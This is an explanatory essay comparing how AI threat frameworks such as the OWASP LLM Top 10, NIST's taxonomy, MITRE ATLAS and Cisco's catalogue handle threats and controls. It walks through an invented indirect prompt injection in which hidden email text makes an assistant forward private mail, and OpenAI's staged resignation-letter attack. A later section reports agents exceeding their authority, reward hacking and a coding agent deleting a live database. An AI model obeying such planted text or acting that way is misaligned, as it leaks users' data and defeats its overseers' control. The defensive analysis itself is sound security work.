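# Should AI threat frameworks list security controls or only threats?

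## Threats, controls and what a threat model is for

An AI threat framework is a published catalogue of the ways people can attack AI systems and the ways those systems can fail. Developers, security teams and auditors use these catalogues as a starting point when they examine a particular system. A typical entry describes an attack, the part of the system it affects and the damage it can cause. Some catalogues also recommend defences in each entry, while others list them separately or leave them out. How a framework should handle defences is partly a practical question and partly a confusion over terms, because people often use "threat model" to mean both the catalogue and the analysis a team produces with it.

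Threat modelling is much older than the AI threat catalogues. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, when organisations began to share computers and had to keep outsiders away from sensitive systems. The paper reports that threat modelling by hand still takes weeks to months, which partly explains the appeal of a ready-made catalogue.

### An email assistant and a hostile email

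Suppose a company connects an assistant built on a large language model to an employee's mailbox, so that the assistant can read every message and send new ones. A stranger sends the employee what looks like a newsletter, with an order hidden in white text on a white background to forward the ten most recent emails to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of unread mail, the assistant opens the newsletter, treats the hidden text as an order and forwards the emails. This is prompt injection, an attack in which a language model treats text supplied to it as an instruction that its operator never gave.

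The example is invented, but OpenAI staged a similar attack while testing the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its AI browser. According to CyberScoop, an automated attacker planted an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user then asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation. The Decoder reports that the possible effects of a real attack of this kind include forwarded emails, money transfers and deleted cloud files.

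The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is a common reference for vocabulary, but its *threat* entry has some twenty wordings. Most start from "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation, its assets or other people. One makes a threat "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which seems closer to half of a definition of risk. A workable summary is that a **threat** is a way in which someone could attack a system, or in which it could fail, so that harm follows. The assistant's threat is that an outsider could extract private mail by hiding instructions in a message, and it exists before any such message arrives. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a working draft from the consortium that writes the web's standards, describes an attack as a threat carried out. A threat doesn't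 require an attacker, since the assistant could also send private mail to the wrong Anna.

A **vulnerability** is the condition that lets the threat become real; NIST's *vulnerability* entry includes a nearly identical definition. The assistant has two vulnerabilities. Its language model receives the employee's request and the newsletter as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from content to be read. The assistant can also send mail without anyone's approval. Both vulnerabilities come from the assistant's design rather than from programming errors. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists design decisions alongside defects as causes of vulnerabilities.

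**Risk** adds quantity. Most of the definitions in NIST's *risk* entry make it a function of two things, the damage if the event occurs and the likelihood that it will. The simplest such function is a product. Suppose 200 hostile emails reach the mailbox in a year, the assistant obeys one in fifty, and each leak costs the company 5,000 euros. The expected loss is then

200 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 20,000 euros a year.

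These figures are made up. A real team would have the most trouble with the one-in-fifty figure, because attackers rewrite their emails when the old ones stop working.

A **control**, which some frameworks call a mitigation, is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a threat. NIST's *security control* entry mostly describes safeguards or countermeasures "prescribed for an information system or an organization", which ties a control to a particular system or organization. The company might make the assistant ask the employee before it writes to any new address (prevention), alert the security team when it forwards many messages at once (detection), or let it read only the last week's mail (limitation). Suppose the approval step reduces successful leaks to one in a thousand hostile emails. The same calculation now gives 1,000 euros a year. This is the **residual risk**, the risk that remains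 after the chosen controls are in place. NIST defines the term in much the same way. The residual risk from prompt injection is unlikely to reach zero. George Chalhoub, an assistant professor, told Fortune (2025), "There will always be some residual risks around prompt injections", and attributed this to the nature of systems that interpret ordinary language and act on it.

### The four questions

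According to Tufts University, the security consultant Adam Shostack first set out four questions for threat modelling in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. In 2020 a group of practitioners and researchers, including Shostack, adopted the questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of the field's values and principles. The wording of the questions here comes from the Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* page, and the answers are the assistant's.

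The team answers *What are we working on?* by drawing the system. W3C asks for a diagram of the components and the data flows between them, with a dictionary that explains each one. The assistant's diagram has an employee, a mailbox, a language model, a sending function and anyone who knows the employee's address. The important boundary is between the mailbox and the model, because strangers control what is in the mailbox. W3C also asks who else the system affects. Here that includes the employee's correspondents, whose emails are in the mailbox and who never agreed to let an assistant read them.

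*What can go wrong?* A team can brainstorm or check the diagram against a list of known threats. W3C describes several ways to use such a list: the team can try every threat on each component, follow each data flow, or take each threat in turn and look for places where it applies. A team using the entry for prompt injection will ask where untrusted text enters the model and find the mailbox. Other lists would add threats such as a stolen password or picking the wrong Anna.

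W3C sorts answers to the question "What are we going to do about it?" into four categories: eliminate, reduce, transfer and accept. Each gives the company a different assistant, or at least different costs.

| Response | What the company does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Takes away the sending function, so that the assistant only drafts | Hidden text can still distort a summary |
| Reduce | Makes the employee approve every message to a new address | A busy employee approves without reading |
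| Transfer | Signs a contract under which the supplier pays for leaks | The stranger still has the mail |
| Accept | Changes nothing and records the decision | The whole original risk |

If the company chooses the approval step and accepts the rest, its answer to the third question is that choice and the reasons for it.

*Did we do a good enough job?* The team tests this by planting its own hostile emails and counting how many get through. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, run by a non-profit that publishes free software-security guidance, also advises reviewing the threat model whenever a system's design or data flows change, and after an incident. An assistant that gains access to a shared drive therefore needs its threat model reviewed again. OpenAI went through this process with Atlas. Its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, and the company responded with a newly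 trained model and stronger safeguards around it. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI trained the update directly against attacks like the resignation email, but concedes that prompt injection is not going away.

The word "enough" comes from the Manifesto. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, asks only whether "we" did a good job, and W3C follows him. The Manifesto's wording suits the assistant better because a team with 1,000 euros of residual risk has to decide whether that is tolerable, and further work won't remove the need to decide.

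### One system, or thousands

A threat model is an analysis of one particular system, and it normally ends in chosen controls because answering the third question means choosing them. The literature is nearly unanimous on this. OWASP says a threat model usually includes a list of actions for each threat. Crossman and colleagues, citing OWASP, expect a list of mitigations to match the list of threats. In a No Starch Press chapter on AI threat modelling, the work ends in a report that recommends specific mitigations. W3C requires authors to describe the response to every threat.

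The Manifesto is a little ambiguous about where threat modeling should stop. It calls threats the "output" of a threat model, which then inform later decisions about design and testing. Going by that sentence alone, one could stop after the second question. But the same page warns against "Admiration for the Problem", its name for analysis that never reaches a practical solution. An example would be a company that knew all about hidden instructions but neither changed the assistant nor decided to accept the risk.

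A threat framework, by contrast, has to serve thousands of systems that its writers will never see. They cannot answer the first question for each system, and without that answer they cannot settle the third. Approval before sending is a sensible control for the email assistant, but it is useless for a chatbot that cannot send anything and impractical for a company whose software sends ten thousand automatic replies a day. The writers can still offer controls as candidates, or they can list only the threats and still have a usable catalogue for the second question.

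von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, built a tool called ThreatFinderAI in which the two things are easy to tell apart. The user draws one system with symbols that stand for AI components, such as training data or a model. The tool reads the components off the diagram and looks them up in existing catalogues (those of the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS). Back comes a list of threats, not all of them relevant, and the user decides which belong in the threat model. A further query brings up possible controls, which the tool finds through the stage of the system's life at which the threat arises. Monitoring how people use a model, for instance, goes with the production stage.

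For teams that want a figure for residual risk, the tool does more than the multiplication above. Experts estimate the best and worst cases for the cost of an incident and for the number of incidents, and state how confident they are in each. The tool fits a log-normal distribution to the costs, since a few losses may be far larger than the rest, and a Poisson distribution to the counts. It then runs 100,000 simulations and reports an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic loss. All of these numbers apply only to the system being assessed. The catalogues supplied raw material, including candidate controls, but a person had to choose from it, and a tool could have taken the controls from a different source than the threats.

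W3C's guide falls between the two cases. It calls for working groups to write reusable threat models for web specifications, which many different products will then implement, and to include a response to every threat. So a document for many readers can contain controls. This is easier for W3C because a specification already fixes much of the system. Even then, the guide lets authors stay general. For example, a specification that relies on encrypted connections can name working encryption as the expected response without explaining how the encryption works. Teams that build the products are expected to add their own decisions to the model.

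The claim that threat models should list controls is therefore more or less true of the document that the company writes about its email assistant. Whether threat frameworks should list them is an open question about publishing. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine shows how easily the two issues are confused. It matches a catalogue of attacks to the Manifesto's second question and a separate catalogue of mitigations to the third, and says that "taxonomy alone is insufficient". The team does need both answers, but that doesn't mean both have to come from the same catalogue.

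### The two positions

One position is that threat descriptions should be kept apart from controls because controls go out of date faster. On this view, hidden instructions in an email will be recognisable as a threat for years, while the best available defence may change with the next model or product update, so a document that combines the two goes out of date as soon as its controls do. The controls can go in a separate list or in someone else's document. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes a similar point about how quickly controls age when it says that "security measures become obsolete before implementation", but that remark is about the pace of AI adoption in general, not about how to organise a catalogue.

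The other position is to list threats and controls together, because describing a threat without a response helps few readers. Someone who has just learned that an AI assistant can follow instructions in an email wants to know what to do about it, and may never open a second document. W3C leans this way for its own threat models, telling authors to concentrate on threats with known responses, including accepting the risk, and to turn vague "areas of concern" into something a developer can act on.

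We can use the frameworks' revision histories to check whether controls really do age faster than threats. The rest depends on who has to work with the framework, so we apply three tests: upkeep, or the work of keeping the entries and their cross-references correct; audit, or what an outsider can verify against the document; and use by non-specialists, such as a small company that has bought an email assistant and employs nobody who could work out the controls a framework leaves out.

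## Three ways frameworks arrange threats and controls

Prompt injection is a convenient entry to compare because nearly every large AI threat framework covers it. The frameworks describe the attack in similar ways but differ a good deal in how they handle controls. A **bundled framework** puts control advice in the threat entry itself. A framework with **linked lists** has separate entries for threats and controls, each with its own identifier, and cross-references them. A **threats-only framework** describes the attack and leaves controls to its users or to other documents.

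### Controls inside the threat entry

The best-known bundled framework is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks in software built on large language models. OWASP (2026) released the newest edition on 3 August 2026 and says it contains explanations, attack scenarios and "actionable mitigations", with references to outside frameworks. Prompt injection again ranks first.

The 2025 edition's entry shows the form in detail. It opens with a description that separates direct injection, where the hostile text is in the user's own prompt, from indirect injection, where the text arrives in a web page or file that the model reads. The hostile newsletter is an indirect injection. Seven prevention strategies follow:

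- restrict the model's role through its standing instructions
- define and check the expected format of its output
- filter what goes in and what comes out
- give the application as few permissions as possible
- require human approval for high-risk actions
- mark external content as untrusted
- test the system with simulated attacks

Nine example attacks follow, one of them against an email assistant, and then further reading and references to the matching techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The company with the email assistant would find its approval step among the strategies. But each strategy gets only a sentence or two, so the company would still have to work out which actions need approval and how to keep a busy employee from approving them without checking.

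A framework that bundles threats with controls can also use references. In a September announcement, OWASP (2026) says the new edition expands its mappings to NIST, ATLAS, the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses and OWASP's own Top 10 for AI agents. A mapping is a table of references between entries, most often between threats and controls. These references lead mainly to other organisations' catalogues, and a reader who ignores them will still find some controls.

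According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the list's ranking gives 75% of the weight to practitioners' votes and the rest to data from 6,639 real incidents. Few of the recorded incidents involved prompt injection. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block the attack that few successful cases reach the public databases. If so, a threat's place in the incident data depends partly on the controls already in use, so nobody can rank threats from that data without considering controls. But the low count could also mean that voters overrate the threat.

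This list doesn't cover every threat to the email assistant. The project leads said that when a model has tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions, "the risk moves to the OWASP Agentic Top 10". The assistant can call a function that sends email, so its owner needs both lists. A bundled entry puts a threat next to its controls, but the threats to one system can still be spread over several documents.

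OWASP's presentation of the new edition doesn't explain why the entries include mitigations. The project leads' principle for choosing controls is to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. This principle favours the approval step over another round of training, but it would be equally good advice in a separate list of controls.

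The OWASP AI Exchange is harder to classify. It is an online guide of more than 300 pages that covers all kinds of AI, including systems without a language model. Its *0. AI Security Overview* directs readers who want to act on a threat to the Controls section under that threat, so to the reader it is a bundled framework. For indirect prompt injection, the controls include input segregation, which means marking off untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions.

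Yet the Exchange's controls also have their own entries. OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* gives the control "monitor use" a permanent address, so that any threat entry can link to it. The control is to log who used a model, when, and with what inputs and outputs, and to look for patterns that may indicate an incident. The company could use it to notice an assistant forwarding ten emails in a row. The description refers to other controls, such as rate limits, human oversight and the handling of suspicious inputs. A separate chapter contains general controls, including governance and data limitation, and a "periodic table" lists the controls for each threat.

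The Exchange's readers get bundled pages, while its editors maintain something close to linked lists. A framework can therefore keep a control in one place and still show it beside every threat it helps with, so the choice between the two positions is less stark than it is usually presented.

The Exchange does explain why it keeps everything together. It says that people mainly struggle to find the right information and then to understand it well enough to act, and it blames guidance that is fragmented, inconsistent and sometimes outdated. It aims for "a coherent resource instead of a fragmented set of disconnected separate resources", though it concedes that this is much harder than letting everyone write their own. This argument supports keeping threats and controls in one resource, but it doesn't require controls inside each threat entry, since two linked lists on one website would also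 meet the aim.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), bundles threats with controls in larger groups. It puts related attacks in one section and usually ends the section with a shared discussion of mitigations. The section on indirect prompt injection covers attacks on a system's availability, integrity and privacy, then defences against all of them. The section on direct attacks also ends with mitigations.

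The paper's defences against indirect injection include training a model to rank instructions by how far it should trust their source, and writing prompts that help it separate trusted from untrusted text. None gives full protection, so the paper suggests that designers assume some injections will succeed and, for example, let the model reach untrusted data only through a narrow interface. The paper discusses defences in more detail than OWASP's short strategies do, but readers have to pick the usable measures out of several paragraphs of research.

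Only the attacks have identifiers, so a team can put an attack's code straight into its own threat model but has to cite the section for a defence. Indirect prompt injection, for example, is NISTAML.015. The index lists it under availability, integrity and privacy because an attacker can use it for different ends. The email leak belongs under privacy, which also has a separate entry for compromising connected resources, such as a mailbox.

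NIST also says it covers defences to make the limitations of widely used mitigations better known, so that organisations get more out of their efforts. This requires explaining where a control fails, which a bare reference from one list to another can't do. The report makes no recommendation about how much risk to tolerate, which it describes as "highly contextual". It thus treats controls as general enough to publish in a framework, but leaves the acceptance of residual risk to the threat model.

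NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) keeps the subtitle "A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations". Its abstract again pairs the problems of each system's life cycle with methods for mitigating attacks, and changes little apart from replacing "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

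The draft does have a new focus, which NIST (2026) describes in its bulletin as attacks on agentic systems "and corresponding mitigations". Agentic systems take actions through tools, as the email assistant does. The 2025 edition gave their security less than a page. The draft also has a new index of attacks on agents, but the bulletin mentions no index of mitigations, so attacks will probably remain easier to cite than defences.

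### Separate lists joined by references

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS. Each attack method, or technique, has an identifier that begins with AML.T, and each mitigation has one that begins with AML.M. The prompt injection technique and one of its controls look like this, with the descriptions shortened:

| Field | Threat record | Control record |
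|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0051 | AML.M0020 |
| Name | LLM Prompt Injection | Generative AI Guardrails |
| Description | An attacker crafts text that makes a language model act in ways its operator did not intend | Filters, rules or classifiers check what enters and leaves the model |
| References | The attacker's goal and narrower forms of the attack, including direct and indirect injection | The techniques that the control bears on, including AML.T0051 |

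On the ATLAS website, the page for guardrails links to prompt injection (AML.T0051), with a short note on how guardrails help against it. The page for prompt injection links back, so readers can look up either the controls for an attack or the attacks a control is meant to address. Guardrails are also linked to jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety rules, and to the leakage of private data. Prompt injection has other controls, including training that aligns the model with safety policies.

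This many-to-many structure lets MITRE describe guardrails once and use the description for several threats. OWASP's Top 10 instead repeats advice that applies to more than one threat. For instance, several of the 2025 entries recommend limiting permissions, each in slightly different words to suit its own threat. ATLAS can tailor its advice less, because a general description has to cover every linked technique and only the short note is specific to one. The link between the two records also doesn't show how many injections the guardrails would stop.

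ATLAS is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, which also lists techniques and mitigations separately. MITRE may have copied the format because security teams already knew it, so the separation is poor evidence that MITRE thinks AI controls go out of date faster than AI threats.

The Risk Map from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, takes the separation further, with separate files for risks, controls, the components of an AI system, and personas, which are roles such as the creator or user of a model. The files use a structured text format that both people and programs can read. The map began in Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a set of principles and tools for protecting AI systems, and Google later donated the map to the coalition.

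In the risks file, the prompt injection record has a title, a description, and references to controls and personas. In Google's version, the controls were input validation, output validation, and adversarial training and testing (exposing a model to attacks so that developers can find and correct its weaknesses). The input validation record in the controls file contains the full text on that control, with references to the components where a team would apply it and the risks it addresses.

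A team working on the email assistant could look up prompt injection and follow the references to input validation. Or it could start with the component that handles input, find the controls that apply there, and go from those to the risks. The second route suits a team that has just drawn its system diagram. Components, risks and controls also correspond fairly well to the Manifesto's first three questions.

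None of this shows whether Google or CoSAI expects controls to change faster than risks. Developers commonly divide structured data into files by type, and doing so would be useful even if both lists changed at the same speed. The donated material presents risks and controls in one map, so readers can find a response to prompt injection without leaving the framework.

### Threats without controls

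The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (December 2025) catalogues threats in much finer detail, and its entries include no controls. It arranges the threats in a hierarchy of 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. An objective is what the attacker wants, a technique is a method of getting it, and a subtechnique is a more detailed pattern of attack. The framework also has 25 categories of harmful content, which the other security catalogues mostly omit.

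Cisco gives direct prompt injection the identifier AITech-1.1. The first number stands for the objective, goal hijacking, and the second for the technique's position under that objective. The entry describes an attacker who manipulates prompts to override a system's instructions, get around its safety limits or redirect it to the attacker's ends. Goal hijacking has three other techniques, including indirect injection, which threatens the email assistant. Cisco lists each technique under a single objective but acknowledges that many serve several. NIST handles this overlap by repeating an identifier under every goal it fits.

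Cisco recognises a fourth level below the subtechniques, called procedures, which are the exact instructions and tools that an attacker uses. It leaves these out of its catalogue because they are "already quite numerous and rapidly changing". This is the closest the report comes to claiming that a framework should leave out fast-changing material, and Cisco makes no such argument about controls.

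Cisco plans to add controls. It intends to publish best practices and mitigation techniques in six areas, from content safety to infrastructure. Examples include prompt injection detection for running systems and, for agents, sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted environment. The report also describes the framework as a source of practical guidance for implementing technical controls, which suggests that Cisco sees controls as part of its own work rather than another organization's.

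Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco bought in 2024, had earlier published a taxonomy that listed mitigations alongside threats. Cisco may have changed its mind about including them after the acquisition, but it has published a plan to add mitigations, so the first version of its own framework was more likely incomplete. That makes it a weak example of a framework that leaves out controls on principle.

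For now, Cisco's users have to choose controls themselves. The report suggests that a team consider its business priorities, risk appetite, industry, legal obligations and system architecture when deciding what to test, and says these factors then affect which controls it implements. Cisco can't know these details about its readers, but OWASP couldn't either and still offered seven strategies.

Two collections from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) don't quite fit any of the three arrangements. The AI Risk Repository contains risks extracted from published frameworks and sorted by cause and subject. It is a threats-only catalogue by itself, but a separate repository holds 2,206 mitigations from 47 documents. The two repositories don't link individual mitigations to individual risks the way AML.M0020 is linked to AML.T0051.

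Whereas an ATLAS entry is MITRE's own account of an attack or defence, an entry in MIT's repositories records material from another document, with its source and the researchers' classification. Similar advice can therefore appear many times because many organisations gave it. This helps show how often guidance recommends human approval, for example, but a company protecting an email assistant would have to sort through the duplicates. The risk repository also came first, so MIT's separation of risks and controls may reflect the order in which the researchers worked rather than a theory about how controls age.

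The table gives the arrangement in each framework and the people responsible for its controls.

| Framework | Arrangement | What an entry holds | Who maintains the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Bundled | Explanation, attack scenarios, mitigations and mappings | Contributors to OWASP's GenAI Security Project |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Bundled for readers, with separately addressed controls | Threat description and a Controls section | More than 170 authors under a lead editor |
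| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 and its draft successor | Bundled by group of attacks | Attacks with identifiers, usually followed by shared mitigations and their limits | The report's authors, at NIST and partner organisations |
| MITRE ATLAS | Linked lists | One technique or one mitigation, with an identifier and references | MITRE |
| CoSAI Risk Map | Linked lists | One risk, control, component or persona, with references where they apply | CoSAI, from material donated by Google |
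| Cisco, December 2025 | Threats only | Identifier, description and place in the hierarchy | Users, until Cisco publishes its planned mitigations |
| Robust Intelligence taxonomy | Bundled | Threat description and mitigations | Robust Intelligence, which Cisco bought in 2024 |
| MIT repositories | Two separate collections | One risk or one mitigation from a published document, with its classification | MIT researchers compile them; the source documents' authors write them |

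## Do controls change faster than threats?

The main argument for keeping controls out of a threat framework has three premises:

1. Threats are stable. An accurate description of prompt injection will still be accurate in several years.
2. Controls change fast. The best defence against prompt injection may be a different one after the next model release.
3. A text that combines the two goes out of date as soon as either part does, so the whole text ages at the faster rate.

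It follows that a framework should describe threats alone, or at least put its controls in a separate list.

An invented example shows how much depends on the two rates. Suppose that over a year one threat description in twenty goes out of date, while two in five pieces of control advice do. If these changes are independent, the share of bundled entries that are still fully correct at the end of the year is

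0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

A threats-only catalogue would still be 95% correct, but the figure is that high only because the example assumes that control advice goes out of date eight times as fast as threat descriptions. If the two rates were swapped, the same calculation would favour leaving out the threats instead. The argument therefore needs evidence of how quickly threats and controls actually change, and the frameworks' version histories are the obvious place to look.

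### Seven years of ATT&CK

MITRE's ATT&CK, the general catalogue of cyberattacks that MITRE modelled ATLAS on, has a long public record of revisions. Its largest part, Enterprise, covers company networks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April list 222 enterprise techniques and 44 mitigations, and its *Updates* for October list 227 techniques and the same number of mitigations. In both releases, MITRE's only changes to the enterprise mitigations were patches, which fix things like typos and web addresses without giving an entry a new version number.

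The older releases show a similar pattern. The version 13 figures below come from Industrial Cyber's *ATT&CK v13 released, now offers ICS asset refactoring, analytics pseudocode*, and the others from MITRE's release notes, beginning with *Updates July 2020* (2020).

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (v7) | 156 | 272 | no total given |
| October 2020 (v8) | 177 | 348 | no total given |
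| October 2021 (v10) | 188 | 379 | no total given |
| 2023 (v13) | 196 | 411 | no total given |
| October 2023 (v14) | 201 | 424 | 43 |
| April 2024 (v15) | 202 | 435 | 43 |
| October 2024 (v16) | 203 | 453 | 44 |
| April 2025 (v17) | 211 | 468 | 44 |
| October 2025 (v18) | 216 | 475 | 44 |
| April 2026 (v19) | 222 | 475 | 44 |
| October 2026 (v20) | 227 | 479 | 44 |

The early totals are missing, but a good substitute is the 40 categories of enterprise mitigation that MITRE created in July 2019, according to its *Updates* (2019). The list of controls has therefore grown by about four entries in seven years, while techniques increased by 46% and sub-techniques by 76% between July 2020 and October 2026.

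These figures seem to reverse the argument, since the threats keep changing and the controls hardly change. But a list of threats can grow without its existing entries going out of date. MITRE added techniques in October 2026 and retired no enterprise technique, so a team still using the April edition would have missed the additions, but the enterprise techniques it read about would all still have been listed. ATT&CK gives decent support to the claim that threats are stable if that means the entries last, but no support if it means the list is complete.

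The mitigation count also leaves out many of ATT&CK's controls, because a control can detect a threat as well as prevent it, and ATT&CK lists its detection advice separately from its mitigations. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for October describe the replacement of all the detection advice in the technique entries with 691 detection strategies and 1,739 analytics, which describe what a security team should look for on a particular kind of system. In MITRE's *Inside Cybersecurity*, a reposted news item, ATT&CK's defence lead Lex Crumpton calls the change "nothing short of a complete restructuring". MITRE therefore rebuilt much of ATT&CK's defensive content while the mitigation count stayed at 44.

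### What the counts measure

That restructuring was an editorial decision, not a sign that attackers had made every old detection useless. Most of the large jumps in ATT&CK's history have similar explanations. The clearest example is the July 2019 release that produced the 40 mitigation categories.

Until then, ATT&CK was a bundled framework, with free-text mitigation advice in each technique. MITRE split up these texts, sorted the pieces into categories and withdrew more than 200 old mitigation entries, but changed no techniques. The number of listed mitigations fell by four-fifths in one summer, although the controls still existed. MITRE also tightened its standard for what counts as a mitigation. It removed application whitelisting, which lets only approved programs run, from quite a few techniques because it had been listed there as a last resort, not because it had become less effective.

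A year later the technique count fell from 266 to 156. MITRE had introduced sub-techniques, and most of the ones it listed as new were either old techniques it had moved or behaviour it had already described in a broader entry. It also dropped an entry called Commonly Used Port, because the description fitted most harmless network traffic.

MITRE reorganised the industrial part of ATT&CK on a smaller scale in April 2026, reducing its techniques from 83 to 79. For instance, it moved Default Credentials under a new technique called Insecure Credentials. Factory-set passwords are as dangerous as before, but they no longer count as a separate technique.

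Additions can reflect demand as much as attacks. In its *Updates* for October 2019, MITRE reports adding or revising 36 techniques for cloud services because of "overwhelming demand", even though few cloud incidents had been publicly reported. The attacks may well have been common by then, so the date a technique entered the catalogue is weak evidence of when attackers began using it.

The flat count of 44 mitigations should be read with the same caution. One of the categories is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Years of new advice can fit within a category this broad, and MITRE can revise its note on how the measure applies to a given technique without adding to the total. The count is good evidence that the categories of control are stable, but it doesn't show whether the advice within them is.

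### ATLAS and the OWASP list

ATLAS is younger than ATT&CK, and its counts have changed differently. When the ATLAS website launched in June 2021, MITRE (2021) listed 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and no mitigations. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for ATLAS lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 26 mitigations for version 5.0.0, under the heading of September 2025. LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS* lists 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 32 mitigations for version 5.4.0, released in February 2026.

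Techniques and sub-techniques together therefore grew by 25% in about five months, and mitigations by 23%. These percentages are uncertain because the later figures are second-hand. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* already gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 in November, so most of the growth may have come in the first two months. An undated page from EC-Council, a security training company, lists 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 35 mitigations.

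MITRE's own account, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), credits a project that began in 2024 with adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 10 mitigations to ATLAS. That is a little over four threats for each control, roughly the same ratio as in version 5.0.0. Cunningham and Dotter also report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases to deliver updates faster, which suggests that MITRE expects the list of AI threats to keep changing.

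Neither list in ATLAS looks stable, and neither is clearly changing faster. The new threats in version 5.0.0 were mostly about agents, including ways to poison an agent's memory or use its tools to smuggle out data. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. When products offered plugins, "plugin" was the usual word for a tool that a language model could call, but the term became outdated as those products did.

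OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications always has ten entries, which makes it useful for seeing which threats stay on the list from one edition to the next. The table compares the first edition, from 2023, with the 2025 edition.

| 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Excessive Agency | Excessive Agency |
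| Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply Chain |
| Insecure Output Handling | Improper Output Handling |
| Training Data Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning |
| Model Denial of Service | Unbounded Consumption |
| Overreliance | Misinformation |
| Insecure Plugin Design | No entry of its own |
| Model Theft | No entry of its own |
| No entry of its own | System Prompt Leakage |
| No entry of its own | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |

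Eight of the ten threats remained in some form, though three of those eight changed scope. For example, Model Denial of Service covered overloading a model, while Unbounded Consumption also covers running up the owner's bill and copying a model by questioning it at length. It also includes much of what was Model Theft. The two additions concern a developer's standing instructions to a model and the databases from which a model retrieves documents. Both were common in products by 2025, so the additions reflect how people were building software.

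The controls in the prompt injection entry held up at least as well. In 2023 OWASP already recommended limiting the model's permissions, requiring human approval for sensitive actions and separating outside content from the user's prompt. All three are among the seven strategies in the 2025 edition, so a company that had followed the 2023 advice for its email assistant would have had little to undo. The 2025 edition also added measures such as filtering and simulated attacks. This is only one entry, and the most prominent one, but it fits poorly with the idea that control advice goes out of date much faster than the threat it addresses.

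### Cisco redraws its categories

Cisco replaced the first version of its catalogue after nine months, even though the catalogue has the least control advice of the large frameworks. This suggests that controls are not what makes catalogues go out of date. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains two changes to the top level of the hierarchy, which one would expect to be the most stable.

In the first version, goal hijacking and jailbreaking were separate objectives, and prompt injection came under goal hijacking. Cisco found the distinction hard to apply. Many of the same methods work for both kinds of attack, and Cisco expects five researchers would disagree about how to classify the hardest cases. The overlap also made the labels for its detection software less reliable. The second version moves jailbreaking under goal hijacking and makes finer distinctions, such as where the hostile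 input came from, at lower levels.

The merger is another example of editing policy, since the attacks had not changed. Cisco gave the freed identifier, OB-002, to a new objective called Agentic Autonomy Failures, so an older threat model that cites OB-002 for jailbreaking now points to a different objective unless it also specifies the version.

The new objective covers agents that go wrong without anyone outside telling them to. It has eight subtechniques under three techniques:

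- excessive agency, in which an agent exceeds the authority it has
- goal drift, in which it changes course on its own
- reward hacking, in which it pursues the appearance of success, for instance by gaming the metric that measures its work

If the email assistant skipped the approval step and wrote to a new address with no hostile newsletter involved, that would be excessive agency. Cisco's example is a coding agent that deleted a live database during a change freeze in July 2025. Cisco also cites the OpenAI agents that broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, an incident it classifies as both reward hacking and excessive agency.

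These incidents are recent, but the threats are older than Cisco's entry for them. OWASP has listed excessive agency since 2023, and *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to research from the mid-2010s. A threat can stay the same for a decade while the catalogues take most of that time to add it. For a reader who has only the catalogue, this is not much better than a threat that changes.

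The controls that Cisco suggests for the new objective are older still. They include giving an agent access only to the tools it needs, requiring approval before consequential actions, restricting its network access and keeping complete audit trails. OWASP recommends the first two against prompt injection. Here the threat entry is newer than the control advice, although the argument for separation assumes that controls change faster than threats.

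Threat categories can depend on controls, even in a catalogue that lists none. Cisco separates goal drift from goal hijacking partly because "the controls you would build for each are different". If a new defence worked equally well against both, that reason for separating them would disappear.

### Defences that stop working

The evidence so far mostly goes against the claim that controls change fast. The strongest support for it comes from particular defences, which barely show up in the version counts.

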